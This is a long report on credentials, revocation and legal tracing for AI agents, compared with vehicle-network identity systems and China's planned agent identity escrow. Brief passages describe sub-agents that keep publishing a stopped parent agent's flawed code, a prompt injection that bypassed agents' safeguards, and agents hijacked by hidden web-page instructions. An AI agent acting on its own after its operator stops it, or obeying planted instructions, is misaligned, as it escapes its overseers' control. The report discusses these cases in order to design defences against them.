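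Long blocklists are slow to use because each visitor needs a separate proof for every entry. If one proof took a millisecond, a list of 10,000 entries would take ten seconds, and a list of a million nearly 17 minutes. Blocklists therefore suit a group of hotels with a few hundred banned guests better than the whole internet. The group also needs rules for adding entries, since a hotel could list a guest for writing a bad review.

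### Credentials that expire within the hour

Because agents are usually online, short-lived credentials can replace a revocation list. If credentials last an hour and the issuer refuses to renew a banned agent's, the agent can keep using its credential for at most an hour after the ban, or half an hour on average.

If 100 million agents each renewed one credential an hour, the issuers would have to sign about 28,000 credentials a second. The SCMS at full scale would issue about 9,500 a second. If each agent used a separate credential with each of ten counterparties so that its dealings couldn't be linked, the total would rise to about 280,000 a second, but many machines could share the work.

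The greater drawback is the loss of privacy, because an issuer that renews credentials on demand can see which agents are active and when. Agents could hide this by renewing every hour whether they needed to or not. They could also collect the next day's credentials in advance, as they would in a split-issuance system that shuffles requests, but an agent banned just after collecting them could keep operating for more than 24 hours. As a compromise, agents could collect their certificates in advance through the shuffle, and the issuer could release a short activation code each hour to every agent in good standing.

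Hourly renewal also makes the issuer a single point of failure. If it went offline for two hours, every honest agent would stop working.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a 2026 proposal, explains why some such compromise is unavoidable. A token that a receiver can validate entirely on its own is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. For revocation to work, the receiver has to ask a status service, require a recent renewal or check the whole chain of parent tokens. The proposal notes that renewal slows transactions.

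A hotel could instead download a status list with one bit for each credential, to keep a status service from learning which hotels an agent visits. The list takes 12.5 MB for 100 million credentials before compression, and the issuer can't tell which bit the hotel reads. But each credential must state its position in the list, and hotels can match that number just as they can match a public key.

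### Stopping a swarm of sub-agents

Deochake addresses the case where an operator shuts down an agent but its sub-agents keep working. In his example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator notices that the parent is introducing security flaws and stops it, but the sub-agents continue to publish the parent's code until their tokens expire.

In his design, the parent signs a "heartbeat", a short statement of the current time, every ten seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it authenticates. The service it contacts verifies the signature with the parent's public key, which it has stored in advance, and checks the time against its own clock. Once the parent stops signing heartbeats, all its sub-agents are locked out within 40 seconds, without anyone having to send them a message.

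Deochake reports that this makes the dangerous period 90 times shorter than with a one-hour OAuth token and 7.5 times shorter than with a five-minute certificate. One authentication takes 0.26 milliseconds, and tool calls took 0.71% longer in tests with real language-model agents. Stopping the agent at the top of a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents locked them all out within the predicted time. A prompt injection that got past the agents' other safeguards didn't enable any tool calls after revocation.

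Heartbeats work well for operators who want to stop their own agents, but they don't help 40 hotels exclude a dishonest traveller, because she controls the parent and can keep it signing. An independent issuer would have to sign the heartbeats instead, which amounts to issuing very short-lived credentials. Heartbeats also link a parent's sub-agents to one another, because the sub-agents all show signatures from the same key. If a thief copies the parent's signing key, services have to learn of the theft over the network, as with any stolen key.

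### When an agent has more than one principal

Suppose the traveller and a colleague both authorise the same booking agent, and the agent hires a translation agent. If the traveller withdraws her permission, the booking agent should stop acting for her but keep working for her colleague. Systems that treat delegation as a tree would instead cut off the booking agent and every agent below it.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines which agents should lose authority when a delegation is withdrawn. It represents each delegation as an arrow and finds every agent that a valid chain of arrows connects to an original source of authority, first with the withdrawn arrow and then without it. The agents to revoke are those that are connected only when the arrow is present. In this example, neither agent is revoked, because the colleague's permission still reaches both.

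The system has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If the traveller and her colleague both withdraw their permission and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it treats the other permission as still in place and revokes nothing. Removing both arrows at once avoids this error. In tests on random delegation networks, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

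Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for agents. In 320 withdrawals, an agent still had another valid authorisation. Their method never cut that agent off, while the family-tree method always did. A third method, which revokes only within the company that starts the process, missed agents at other companies in all 880 cases where there were any. The researchers designed the workflows, so these counts don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

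Checking the evidence for a network of 2,000 agents takes about half a second, which is fast enough. But that evidence is about two-thirds the size of the full record of who delegated to whom, so forty hotels that received it would learn a lot about the traveller's other dealings. The method's rule is also wrong for an agent that has itself cheated, which should lose all its permissions, whoever gave them.

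A sub-agent that is offline during a revocation may come back later and present a stored permission. Zhu and Wang therefore have the gatekeeper check an agent's full line of descent before every important action. If any ancestor has lost its authority, the action fails unless someone independent of that ancestor has given the agent a new permission.

### Was the revocation carried out?

A revocation notice can arrive safely and still have no effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates six stages: (1) the issuer records the revocation, (2) the issuer queues a notice, (3) the issuer gets an acknowledgement from the receiver, (4) the receiver stores the notice, (5) every gateway starts to enforce it, and (6) no forbidden action takes effect. A gateway is the software that decides whether to let an agent's request reach a tool.

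In their main experiment, the researchers set up two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer had no sign of a problem, yet 112 of 225 forbidden requests took effect. This happened in all 30 repetitions and again in a second set of 30 on separate machines. Once they restored the connection, the gateways blocked every request.

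The 50% failure rate comes from the set-up, in which disconnected gateways handled 112 of the 225 requests, so it doesn't show how often revocation fails in practice. A test with a live agent, which could choose its next step, gave similar results. With working revocation, the agent made 31 further requests, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 requests, and 145 of them changed files or database records.

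In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues also compared ways to deliver revocations when a fifth of the gateways couldn't receive direct notices. Sending notices and having gateways get any they missed from one another let through 0.9 forbidden requests per gateway. Having gateways check a shared log every ten seconds let through 50.5 but needed a quarter fewer messages. When half of the gateways couldn't receive direct notices, the first method exceeded the researchers' limit on messages.

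An authority should therefore ask each gateway for confirmation before it calls a revocation complete. A company can do this for its own systems because it knows where its gateways are. In an open market, nobody has a full list of the hotels that might accept the agent, so the credential also has to expire on its own in case the revocation doesn't reach some of them.

### Bookings already in progress

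Revocation may also come too late to stop something the agent has already started. Suppose the agent reserved a room in Lisbon, and the hotel's system will turn the reservation into a paid booking at midnight. The authority revokes the agent's credential at 11 p.m., and the operator shuts the agent down. At midnight the hotel charges the traveller anyway, because its system checked the credential when it accepted the reservation and doesn't check again.

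*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that cancelling the task, revoking the token and ending the process can all succeed while actions that depend on the revoked permission still take effect. In its solution, every service involved installs a barrier at the point where an action becomes final. Each service reports which actions it accepted before the barrier and rejects later ones that depend on the revoked permission. The services also account for messages in transit between them. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never turns that into a success.

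The software gave the expected result in all 17 tests. Delayed actions still went through when it only cancelled the task or retired the permission. Also installing the barrier stopped them. The method needs every service provider to cooperate, but the tests included no outside providers. The method also doesn't reverse actions that are already final.

Blocking everything an agent does can also be a mistake. If the agent's credential no longer works, the traveller may be unable to cancel a reservation before the hotel charges her. Hotels could accept a revoked key for a few harmless purposes, such as cancelling a booking or filing an appeal. They would also need a rule for guests who have already checked in, so that a dispute about a company rate doesn't lock someone out of her room.

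### Coming back under a new name

A revoked car can't easily return. The registration authority refuses its enrolment certificate, and the owner needs access to the secure set-up process to get a new one. In IFAL, the enrolment authority decides whether to readmit a car, based on why it was removed and on local registration law.

An agent can quickly generate a new key, so banning its old one does little to keep it out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds almost no work on retiring an agent's credentials when its authority lapses.

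A ban therefore has to apply to something hard to replace, such as the enrolment credential a bank gave the traveller after checking her identity. The bank could refuse to enrol her again, but another bank wouldn't know about the ban. If the banks shared a list of names, they would create a sensitive database of people accused of cheating. Sharing hashed passport numbers instead would add little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second would try them all in about 17 minutes.

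Even a perfect revocation list can't stop a cheat from borrowing or renting someone else's identity. Suppose a credential costs €20 to rent and falsely claiming a company rate saves €40 a night. On a five-night booking the cheat makes €180, even if the credential is revoked a minute after checkout. A ban deters cheating only if a new identity costs more than the cheat can gain before someone notices. Hotels could reduce that gain by limiting what a newly enrolled agent may book.

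The ban should also depend on what caused the misbehaviour. If hidden instructions on a web page hijacked the traveller's agent, the authority should revoke the agent's keys and let her enrol a repaired one. If she told it to lie, replacing the agent would not solve the problem, so the ban should apply to her.

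## Accountability: who can trace an agent to a person

Revocation can keep a dishonest agent away from other hotels, but it doesn't get anyone's money back. For that, a victim usually needs tracing, which means finding the legal person behind a pseudonymous or anonymous action, because a court needs a name. A system can have one power without the other. For example, the vehicle system can cancel all of a car's certificates without telling the misbehaviour authority whose car it is, because other cars only need to recognise which certificates to reject.

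The hotel in Lisbon probably already knows who the traveller is, since she showed her passport at check-in. Tracing matters more when the cheat never appears in person. Suppose an agent claims to represent a hotel that doesn't exist and takes €700 in advance from the traveller's agent. The fake hotel's agent had a valid pseudonymous credential, so the traveller can prove that the credential's holder took her money, but she can't prove who the holder is.

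### Four senses of accountability

People who call an agent "accountable" may mean any of four things, which He and colleagues tell apart by how each one works:

| Sense | How it works | What the traveller has after losing €700 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conduct | Operators or the public can watch what agents do | A good record of the fraud |
| Reputation | Agents have a lasting identity and a track record | A way to warn others |
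| Prevention | Limits and checks block harmful actions | Nothing, because the checks failed |
| A path to a responsible person | An authority can get from the action to a legal person | Someone to sue or prosecute |

He and colleagues require such a path to work whenever someone lawfully uses it, to be closed to everyone else, and to end at one definite person instead of a probable match. A signature on the fake hotel's offer first links the action to the agent, and tracing then links the agent to its principal. If an agent causes harm without signing anything, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

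A designer has to decide how many actions should leave a signed record. An agent could prove its identity once per session, at every request, or in every message. More records make better evidence, but they also give the 40 hotels more records to match with one another's.

### The argument for escrow

He and colleagues use these distinctions to argue for identity escrow, an arrangement that withholds the link to a legal person from everyone except a designated authority. Step by step, the argument is:

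1. A victim of fraud or another legal wrong can't get a legal remedy without a definite person to hold responsible.
2. Visible conduct, reputation and prevention don't supply that person.
3. Counterparties don't need to know the person's name if an authority can find it.
4. An identity system should therefore tie agents to verified people, hide the tie from all businesses, and let only an authority acting under due process uncover it.

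A prison sentence requires identifying a definite person, as does nearly every large claim for damages, but some remedies don't. The traveller may only want her €700 back. If the marketplace holds her payment until she has checked in, it can refund her without finding out who ran the fake hotel. A deposit from the hotel's agent would also work, as long as it grows with the number of bookings. If the deposit were fixed at €700, and a swindler cheated 50 travellers in one evening, each would get back only €14.

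Insurance can also pay victims when nobody knows the culprit's name. In Britain, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by drivers nobody can trace. If one booking in 1,000 ended in a €700 fraud, a charge of 70 cents a booking would cover the losses, before administrative costs. But the swindler would keep committing fraud, and other customers would pay for it. An insurer that wanted to charge risky customers more, or to recover its money, would have to know who they were, and it would then be running a private identity escrow. No affordable deposit or policy would make up for an agent publishing the traveller's medical history. The claim is therefore right about serious harm but much weaker for small financial losses.

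The other three senses mostly fail to identify a person, though a reputation attached to a company's registered name does identify one. It is harder to say how many cases remain after the other three have been applied. The argument by He and colleagues that no preventive system catches everything is surely true, but nobody has measured what gets through. If held payments and spending limits dealt with nearly all of it, the case for a national register of agents would be weaker.

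Counterparties can do without the name only if the authority is willing to act. He and colleagues acknowledge that the victim of an anonymous agent can't find the culprit herself and has to start an official process, which they defend as necessary to keep names away from businesses. Few police forces would pursue that process over €700. If the agent had openly named its principal, the traveller could have sent a demand for payment the next morning. Names are also useful before anything goes wrong. He and colleagues admit that their design weakens the other senses of accountability, because a platform can't ban a person who links a new agent, and no reputation carries over.

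Even if the other claims hold, they show only that some path to a person should exist, not that it should be escrow. A bank or a group of independent organisations could guard that path. Escrow also creates an authority that could abuse its power, so He and colleagues set two conditions for using it. Private companies must be a greater threat to the principal than the state is, and the courts must credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. Where the courts don't, He and colleagues advise, "do not deploy escrow here." Most of the disagreement about escrow is about whether a particular country meets these conditions.

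### China's national agent identity system

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, which state bodies and a private company built together, puts this argument into practice. Several organisations each have part of the link between an agent and a person:

| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's verified identity and a reference number | Any knowledge of her agents |
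| State Information Center, part of the state's economic planning apparatus | The reference number and the keys and addresses of her agents | Her name |
| China Internet Network Information Center, the national domain registry | Each agent's public address and key | Any link to a person |
| Hotels and other services | The agent's address and a record of its requests | The reference number and her name |

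If the traveller used this system, it would work as follows:

1. **Verification.** She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her identity, including her face, and returns only a reference number and a confirmation that she is real. The number is always the same for her at the State Information Center, but any other organisation would get a different one.
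2. **Linking.** She installs a connector, supplied by the State Information Center, on her own computer, phone or cloud account. Her agent generates a key pair, and the State Information Center issues a credential that binds the public key to her, still without knowing her name. She repeats this step for each new agent, but not the face check.
3. **Use.** When a hotel demands accountability, her agent sends a fresh proof that a verified principal stands behind it. The hotel keeps the proof.
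4. **Tracing.** A legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for the agent. It then orders the ministry to turn that number into a name. Only the authority ever has both halves.

Companies link their agents through the business register instead, since their identities are mostly public. The law doesn't currently require anyone to link an agent to a person or company, but services may refuse agents without a link.

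The split protects against businesses and against careless or corrupt staff. The State Information Center holds the agents' records and the ministry holds the names, so a thief who copied only one set could not match agents to names. A thief who copied a single database containing both could, even if its access policy were strict.

It protects the traveller's name, but the 40 hotels could still match their records because her agent has the same public address everywhere. She could avoid this by linking a separate agent for each hotel, since the proofs don't reveal that two agents have the same principal. The State Information Center can still combine all of a person's agents into one profile, and a single order to the ministry would then identify her.

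He and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. Laws and procedures, not cryptography, separate the two halves, so no software would block an improper order. Both bodies belong to one state, which could trace people in bulk if its laws allowed that. The person traced gets no notice. Sub-agents that use the same connector share their parent's keys, so a trace can't distinguish between them.

Nobody can currently audit a complete trace either. Each body may log its own step, but an auditor who combined the logs could also identify people. He and colleagues suggest creating an oversight body with the power to compare the logs under strict rules, and publishing statistics on tracing. Even simple totals would help. If the State Information Center handed over 500 reference numbers in a year when courts approved 300 traces, the totals would show that 200 needed explaining, without revealing any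 names.

The State Information Center can also cut off all of a person's agents at once without knowing who that person is. Its procedures allow this only when an authorised agency formally requests it. He et al. cannot yet say which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

The account comes from insiders. One author is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, the domain registry and the body that manages the business register. They disclose these ties and criticise their own design more thoroughly than most authors do, but the system is closed, so outsiders can't check the description or find out what the connector records.

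He and colleagues expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026, but no report of one seems to have appeared by early December. Two similar Chinese projects, easily mistaken for this one, did go ahead. In July, officials issued the first 2,000 or so traceable identity codes for agents under a new set of national standards, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In October, the domain registry and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that gives agents certificates and a public registration log, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). Neither report mentions the split between the ministry and the State Information Center.

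The ministry's half is already in use for people. In a July 2026 review, republished by 杭州网 as *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), the ministry counted 40 million people with a digital identity and 280 million identity checks. According to 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), the rules allow the service to return only the result of the check when a platform has to verify users but doesn't have to keep their identity documents.

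If the agent system launches, He and colleagues have promised to report how often authorities trace someone, provided the government clears the figure. They warn that a count of zero could mean that the system deters fraud, is too new, or has hardly any users.

### Straw principals

A swindler might pay a student €100 to pass the face check and link some agents. When one of them takes the traveller's €700, the trace works correctly and leads to the student. The researchers call such a person a straw principal, and they expect a market in straw principals because every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts. Their design makes straw principals cheap because the student can link any number of agents after passing the face check once. With 1,000 agents, the swindler would pay ten cents for each.

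A cap on agents per person would raise the price of hiring a straw, someone paid to have agents linked to their name. Making people liable for harm done by agents in their name would also raise it, although a student without savings can't repay much. Tracing an agent to a straw is still useful, because the straw may tell the police who paid. But professional criminals have the most reason to use straws, so tracing works best against ordinary users, who never expected to need protection from it.

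### When the authority abuses its power

Vehicle researchers looked for ways to restrain the tracers themselves. Bißmeyer, Petit and Bayarou, in *CoPRA*, proposed a protocol for "conditional pseudonym resolution", in which each body checks the reason for a trace before it helps. When a car gets a pseudonym certificate, the certificate authority creates a random resolution number. It stores this number with the certificate, while a second authority stores it with the car's long-term identity. After a hit-and-run accident, a trace would go like this:

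1. The police send a data protection agency the evidence, including a signed message that places the car at the scene.
2. The agency checks that the police are entitled to ask. It signs an approval that states what they may learn.
3. The certificate authority checks the evidence and the approval. It gives the police the resolution number, encrypted so that only the second authority can read it.
4. The second authority checks every signature and makes sure that they all refer to the same request. It then returns the car's long-term identity.

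An authority that investigates false messages receives only a temporary number, which is the same for all the certificates in question that belong to one car. The number expires and doesn't identify the car. Bißmeyer and colleagues thus let the authority learn whether two pseudonyms belong to one participant without learning who that participant is. With a single opening key, as in a group signature, the authority would learn both.

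China's system relies on officials to refuse an improper order. In CoPRA, the software at each authority can reject a request that lacks evidence or approval, but collusion can still defeat this safeguard. The two certificate-issuing bodies could keep a joint list. The police, the data protection agency and the certificate authority could together trace anyone. The police and the data protection agency could also do this without the certificate authority if a driver supplied the evidence by reporting an invented accident.

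In tests that only linked pseudonyms, an ordinary server running the protocol handled about 250 requests a minute, a rate of 360,000 a day. The computing work required would therefore not discourage mass tracing, so any limit on the number of traces would have to be set by a rule.

An authority can do harm even if it never learns a name. In *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority* (2017), Chen, Chang and colleagues examined what a compromised misbehaviour authority could do in an early version of the vehicle system. Suppose the authority revokes a car once three other cars have accused it. To count the accusers, the authority has to know which certificates belong to the same car. If a linkage authority provides this information by labelling each certificate with its car's secret seed, the misbehaviour authority can recognise every car in the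 reports, including innocent cars and those that only made a complaint.

Even when the seeds of innocent cars are hidden from it, the misbehaviour authority can get them by making a car look guilty. If one driver has accused the car, the authority can invent two more accusations to reach the threshold, receive the seeds and follow the car's certificates. Chen and colleagues observed that nobody supervised the authority's requests for seeds. In a later design, Brecht and colleagues recommend authorising, limiting and auditing these requests.

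Chen and colleagues proposed that the linkage authority count the accusations itself. It would return a table with random labels instead of seeds, and add random noise to each count so that a planted accusation reveals little. A setting called ε controls the noise, which averages 1/ε accusations up or down. In a simulation with a threshold of ten accusations, an ε of 0.1 made the noise as large as the threshold on average and gave a false-positive rate of about 33%. An ε of 1 gave no false positives, but the noise hid much less. Too much protection against a dishonest authority can therefore lead to innocent drivers being revoked.

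The same trick would work on agents. An investigator who wanted to know where the traveller's agent had been could file a few false complaints against it. Requiring a signed receipt with each complaint would make this harder, as would having a separate body count the complaints.

### The dispute over key escrow

Governments and security researchers have argued for more than 30 years about a related power, government access to encrypted communications. In 1993, the United States proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them with a key split between two federal agencies. China's system uses the same kind of split between institutions for names. Clipper failed, but proposals for "exceptional access" to encrypted messages continued, and prominent cryptographers and security engineers argued against them in reports published in 1997 and 2015.

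He and colleagues take up three of the objections in those reports:

- **A store of keys is a tempting target.** They answer that a thief would have to break into two agencies, which is a good reply to thieves but not to a government.
- **Access mechanisms make systems more complicated and so less secure.** They consider this only partly answered. Their split adds few new cryptographic parts, but it does add institutions that can make mistakes.
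- **Once one government has such a power, others will demand it, and its use will spread.** They concede that no architecture can prevent this. An authority that starts with serious fraud may move on to minor offences and then to routine surveillance.

Identity escrow is a narrower power than key escrow because it reveals who sent a message but not what the message said. With agents, this difference can disappear because the other party, such as a hotel, already has the whole conversation. An authority that obtains the hotel's records and the escrowed name knows both who sent the messages and what they said.

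### Other ways to make someone answerable

**Every agent could openly name its sponsor**, the person or company responsible for it. This is already the industry norm. Its great advantage is that someone harmed by an agent can complain, sue or warn others at once, without asking anyone's permission. Bans also follow the person instead of the agent, and there is no secret list for officials to abuse. Open naming seems clearly right for a hotel's booking agent, because a business that takes money from the public has little claim to anonymity. It is much worse for the traveller, who would have to show her name to 40 hotels to stay at one.

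**Letting the user choose.** In the European Union's planned digital wallets, people hold their own credentials and decide what to show. He and colleagues object that an agent's principal could choose to show nothing, that nobody can make thousands of such choices a day, and that investigators would have no way to learn who the principal is. The first two objections are weaker, because a hotel can refuse to deal with an agent that won't give a name, and a traveller can set rules in advance, such as giving her name only to the hotel where she books. The third is stronger, because someone harmed by an agent they never dealt with had no chance to demand a name.

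He and colleagues also point to a technical gap in the European design. The law bars issuers from tracking users, but current credential formats carry the same issuer signature at every use. An issuer that compared records with a hotel could recognise the signature and so track the user. An anonymous credential would prevent this by disguising the signature.

**Requiring several key holders.** In threshold tracing, any *k* of *n* organisations can uncover a name together, but fewer than *k* learn nothing. It usually uses secret sharing. To divide the number 42 among three holders so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random number, say 15, and works modulo 101. The first holder gets 42 + 15 = 57, the second gets 42 + 2 × 15 = 72, and the third gets 42 + 3 × 15 = 87. The first and third can subtract 57 from 87, halve the result to get 15, and subtract that from 57 to get 42. The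 first holder alone has only 57, which fits every possible secret equally well.

For tracing, the secret would be a decryption key. The traveller's agent would attach her encrypted name to each booking and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted name matches the one in her credential. To trace her, enough holders would each do part of the decryption, without assembling the key in one place. A 2006 design by Köpsell and colleagues, which He and colleagues consider the closest forerunner of their own, used threshold cryptography to reveal a user's identity only to the police.

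The choice of *k* and *n* matters. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one:

| Scheme | Improper trace succeeds | Proper trace succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two holders | 1% | 81% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99% |

Requiring three of five holders to cooperate is about as resistant to abuse and much more dependable. But these figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one government appoints all five and can order them to cooperate, the chance of an improper trace is the chance that it gives the order. He and colleagues accept that the threshold approach resists abuse better than theirs. They didn't adopt it because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, and they expect that the holders would be state appointees anyway. The figures would be more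 realistic if the holders answered to different powers, such as a court, a privacy regulator and a consumer group.

The best argument for allowing no tracing at all is that the power to trace agents harms people even when nobody abuses it. A patient or a whistleblower may avoid using an agent if an authority could later find out who sent it. The criminals whom the power is meant to catch hide behind other people who register agents for them. Held payments and deposits can repay most victims without tracing anyone, and people have bought things anonymously with cash for centuries.

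He and colleagues reply that a system in which nobody can ever be traced provides "immunity" instead of accountability. They add that no country that has addressed the question allows agents to take legally significant actions in full anonymity. The laws they cite cover telephone records, cloud providers and network operators, not agents, and the European Court of Justice struck one of them down in 2014 for intruding too far on privacy. Their stronger point is that an anonymous agent could defraud 10,000 people overnight, while cash limits a thief to what one person can carry.

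None of these approaches has to cover every transaction. For a €140 room, a held payment may be enough. For a €50,000 wire transfer, a bank will demand a name under anti-money-laundering rules, whatever credential the agent presents. Threshold tracing makes most sense between these cases, when a deposit can't cover the potential harm and the parties have no other reason to exchange names.

### Recording who delegated what

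Knowing a name isn't enough to determine who is to blame if several agents were involved. The IETF's November 2026 meeting included a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF holds these sessions to explore a topic before deciding whether to start formal work.

Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds its budget, buys something its principal had ruled out or leaks a secret, someone has to reconstruct which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. But the record needed for this can also expose the principal's reasons, and Flanagan worries about who could piece them together.

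Splitting the record among the agents could reduce the risk. When the traveller's agent hires a translation agent, each could keep its own signed copy of that delegation and pass on nothing about earlier steps. A court could then follow the chain one link at a time, with a separate order for each. This would be slower than searching a central log and would fail if one company had deleted its copy, so the parties would need to agree on how long to keep records.

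### An agent and a victim in different countries

Suppose the traveller lives in Canada, and the fake hotel's agent has a credential from another country, where an escrow system hides its principal. She reports the fraud to the Canadian police. They can't compel the foreign agencies, so Canada has to ask the other government for legal assistance, and a legal authority there has to decide whether to compel them. Even if it does, the trace may end at a straw person. The whole process could take months and cost far more than €700.

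He and colleagues write that no agreements exist for recognising agent identities across borders. When the new Chinese national standards came out, a Chinese standards official similarly said that there is no international consensus yet on how to manage agents' identities, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

| Arrangement | What the traveller can do | What may stop her |
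|---|---|---|
| Openly named sponsor | Contact or sue the sponsor directly | The sponsor is an empty company, or a court abroad won't enforce the judgment |
| User's choice | Refuse to pay until the hotel proves its identity | She has already paid |
| State escrow | Ask the police to request a trace | The other state refuses or never answers |
| Threshold tracing | Ask the police to approach the key holders | Too few holders accept the request |
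| No tracing | Claim on a deposit or a held payment | Nobody arranged one |

A request can also come from a government that wants to punish someone for something that shouldn't be a crime. Suppose a journalist in Canada uses an agent to collect documents about corruption from foreign officials, and the officials' government accuses the agent's unknown principal of theft. Its request looks much like the traveller's, because both include a signed record, an alleged crime and an official stamp. Cryptographic checks can't distinguish the two requests, so a court has to look at the facts and decide whether the conduct would also be a crime in its own country.

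He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts must refuse a tracing request from a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's standard of due process. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries, and offer this prediction as a test of their theory. Having key holders in several countries could reduce the split, since no single government could then trace the journalist alone, but this would also slow the traveller's case.

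Fraudsters would add to the pressure, because they can look for a straw person in whichever country is slowest to answer requests. Marketplaces would come to distrust credentials from that country, and honest people there would then have to pay in advance or reveal their names to deal with strangers abroad.

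## Deployment: why vehicle credentials came late

The SCMS can protect only drivers whose cars have the radio, and in late 2026 few cars do. Brecht and colleagues published the SCMS design in 2018, a year after the US government proposed requiring V2V in all new cars, so the lack of a design doesn't explain the delay.

### The American mandate that never came

US regulators set aside 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for vehicle communication in 1999, and engineers developed a technology related to Wi-Fi for it, called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). On 12 January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication in new light vehicles. Carmakers could have used another kind of radio only if it could communicate with DSRC, according to NHTSA's notice withdrawing the proposal (Federal Register, 2023).

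A rival to DSRC, cellular V2X (C-V2X), soon gained support. It adapts mobile-phone technology so that cars can exchange messages directly, without a phone mast. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the spectrum, gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to unlicensed devices and ordered that most of the rest move from DSRC to C-V2X. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the switch to C-V2X and the smaller band. It still expected V2V to save lives, but said it would need significant analysis before deciding whether to set a standard.

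The FCC completed its rules for C-V2X on 21 November 2024. TRAI's *Consultation Paper on the Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication* (2026), in which India's telecom regulator reviews other countries' rules, explains that American drivers need no individual licence for the radio in their car. The FCC declined to choose a generation of C-V2X for the industry and encouraged companies to agree on one.

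Meanwhile, the US Department of Transportation had published a deployment plan in 2024. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the plan's summary, sets these targets, among others:

| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | All of it |
| Junctions with V2X traffic lights, in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Vehicles | Two carmakers commit to compatible cars | Five compatible models | 20 models with V2X |
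| Credentials | Two SCMS providers show that their systems work together | Two providers use interoperable credentials | No target |

The plan says that its targets imply neither a legal requirement nor dedicated federal funding. None of the targets is set as a share of the cars on the road, so twenty models could mean anywhere from a few thousand cars to millions.

Most progress so far has been at the roadside. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes a $60 million programme with sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. The first two held demonstrations in July and August, and the third was due to follow later in the year. The demonstrations showed traffic lights changing to let emergency vehicles through and cars warning drivers who were about to run a red light. The vehicles included carmakers' own and cars with add-on radios.

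### Europe, China and India

Europe had its own dispute over radios. In March 2019, the European Commission adopted rules that favoured the Wi-Fi-based radio, but member states rejected them in July after supporters of C-V2X objected. Volkswagen still fitted the Wi-Fi-based radio in its new Golf later that year. 范 (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, that Europe has since become neutral between the technologies and that several carmakers, including Volkswagen, have chosen C-V2X. A Golf with only the Wi-Fi-based radio couldn't receive messages sent over C-V2X.

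China chose C-V2X early. In the first half of 2026, 344,000 new passenger cars in China, or 4.03%, had C-V2X as standard, according to market data that 范 cites. That was 13.6% more than a year before. At this rate, the number would take more than five years to double.

China may soon require C-V2X in some new vehicles instead of leaving the choice to carmakers. In July 2026, its transport ministry published a draft standard that would make C-V2X mandatory in new commercial buses and lorries, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. A rule for all vehicles is less certain, because the only evidence for it is one unnamed person in the industry, who told 范 that a working group had begun to draft it. Carmakers can also advertise better safety ratings, and China's rating programme will increase its C-V2X tests from three to six in its 2027 edition.

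India has gone furthest towards a general mandate, though only in draft. According to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026), the road ministry's draft notification, G.S.R. 665(E), would require V2V in every two-wheeler, passenger vehicle and commercial vehicle manufactured from 1 October 2028. Manufacturers that choose to offer V2V earlier, from 1 October 2027, would have to meet a new technical standard, AIS-230.

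AIS-230 is to set the requirements for cybersecurity and secure communication, but 5GAA (2026) pointed out in late August that it was still unfinished. The association supports the mandate and suggests introducing it in stages, partly to allow time to prepare the credential system.

In April 2026, India's telecom regulator, TRAI, was still asking which agency should run the public-key infrastructure (PKI). The country's vehicle-testing body, ARAI (2026), proposed the government office that oversees India's digital certificates as the root authority. That office uses the same certificate format as ordinary websites, while vehicles use a more compact one, so ARAI also proposed a "countersigning bridge" between the two. The carmakers' association, SIAM (2026), describes a similar arrangement in which carmakers and roadside operators run subordinate authorities.

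ARAI calls three conditions non-negotiable: authentic messages, changing pseudonym certificates that prevent tracking, and quick revocation of misbehaving devices. It also wants a national system for detecting misbehaviour to be working before any large rollout. India's 210 million registered two-wheelers alone would need about 218 billion certificates a year if each eventually used 20 a week, as cars do in the SCMS.

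### Why the first buyer gets nothing

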